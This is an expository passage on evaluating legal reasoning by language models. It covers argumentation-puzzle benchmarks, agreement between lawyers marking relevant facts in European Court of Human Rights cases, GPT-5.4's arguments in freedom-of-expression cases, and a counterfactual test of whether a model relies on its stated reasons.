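*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) extended the approach to language models, using puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, answered 54% of the simplest kind correctly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. Newer models may do much better. Auditors can test newer models without worrying that they have memorised the answers, because a program can generate new puzzles of any length.

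### How closely two lawyers agree

Comparisons with a single expert assume that another expert would have given similar reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this by asking two human rights lawyers to mark the words that mattered in 40 Strasbourg cases. The lawyers did this separately for each article that the applicant had invoked, which gave 76 comparisons. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

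κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two lawyers agree about 85% of the words and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The study's average kappa was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56.

The networks' agreement with each lawyer was only 0.09 to 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lawyers' agreement with each other is a fairer standard, and the networks reached between two-fifths and half of that level. Networks that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, with an F1 of about 74 instead of 66, but their agreement with the lawyers hardly changed.

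The task itself partly explains the lawyers' low agreement. Kappa averaged 0.15 for the right to a fair trial and 0.26 for other articles. The right to a fair trial has many parts, and the lawyers did not know which part the applicant had invoked. They also agreed less when the facts were long. Clearer instructions might therefore raise agreement among the lawyers and make the networks look worse by comparison. The lawyers' feedback also suggested that they sometimes marked the same facts but interpreted them differently, a disagreement that counting shared words does not measure.

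Lawyers may agree more about which reasons are bad. While preparing their study, Namazov and colleagues had legal experts judge whether single fragments supported the outcome. The experts rejected more than 90% of them. Their agreement, on another chance-corrected measure, was 0.73 for MaRC's fragments and 0.53 for ISR's. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with Xu and colleagues, but the figures suggest that an auditor could rely on experts more to list unacceptable reasons than to list required ones.

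### When a different argument is sound

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that writes out an argument, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the facts of recent freedom of expression cases. In such cases the court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's answers with the court's in 22 cases. They rated the thoroughness of the model's answers at 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 on average, depending on the prompt.

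The model's predictions were right in 77 to 82% of cases, but always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. The correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning. But the correlation is weak evidence for this because the model leaned toward predicting a violation, so whether it was right depended mainly on which cases involved one. As with clinical answers, the written argument may not reflect what produced the prediction.

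One case concerned photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4, which had not received the parties' submissions, wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That view may have been defensible on the information it had. But an unlawful interference is a violation, so the model was wrong to go on to the later questions without drawing that conclusion, whether or not the court's view of lawfulness was better.

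Overlap scores count every departure from an expert's choice as an error. A norm, however, usually permits many reasons that it does not require. A model breaks the norm if it relies on the identity of the accused state or skips a condition such as imputability. If it reaches its answer through other reasons that the law allows, its disagreement with the court is not in itself misalignment.

The argument for a stricter standard is that a court's reasons have effects beyond the case. Suppose the court condemns a police search because no law authorised it. The state can respond by passing such a law, but that would not help if the court had found the search excessive. A model that gave the first reason when the court gave the second would predict this outcome correctly but could be wrong about the next case. That is an error in a tool that forecasts the court's rulings, but a second sound argument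 might be useful to a judge thinking through a case, provided that the judge examines it.

An auditor can test whether a model relies on its stated argument without judging whether that argument is sound, which a lawyer would still have to do. Suppose the model's only stated argument is that no law authorised the search. Adding a clear law to the facts should then reverse its prediction, whereas the same change should make no difference if the argument is that the search was excessive. This test applies the method of Steging and colleagues to a written case.
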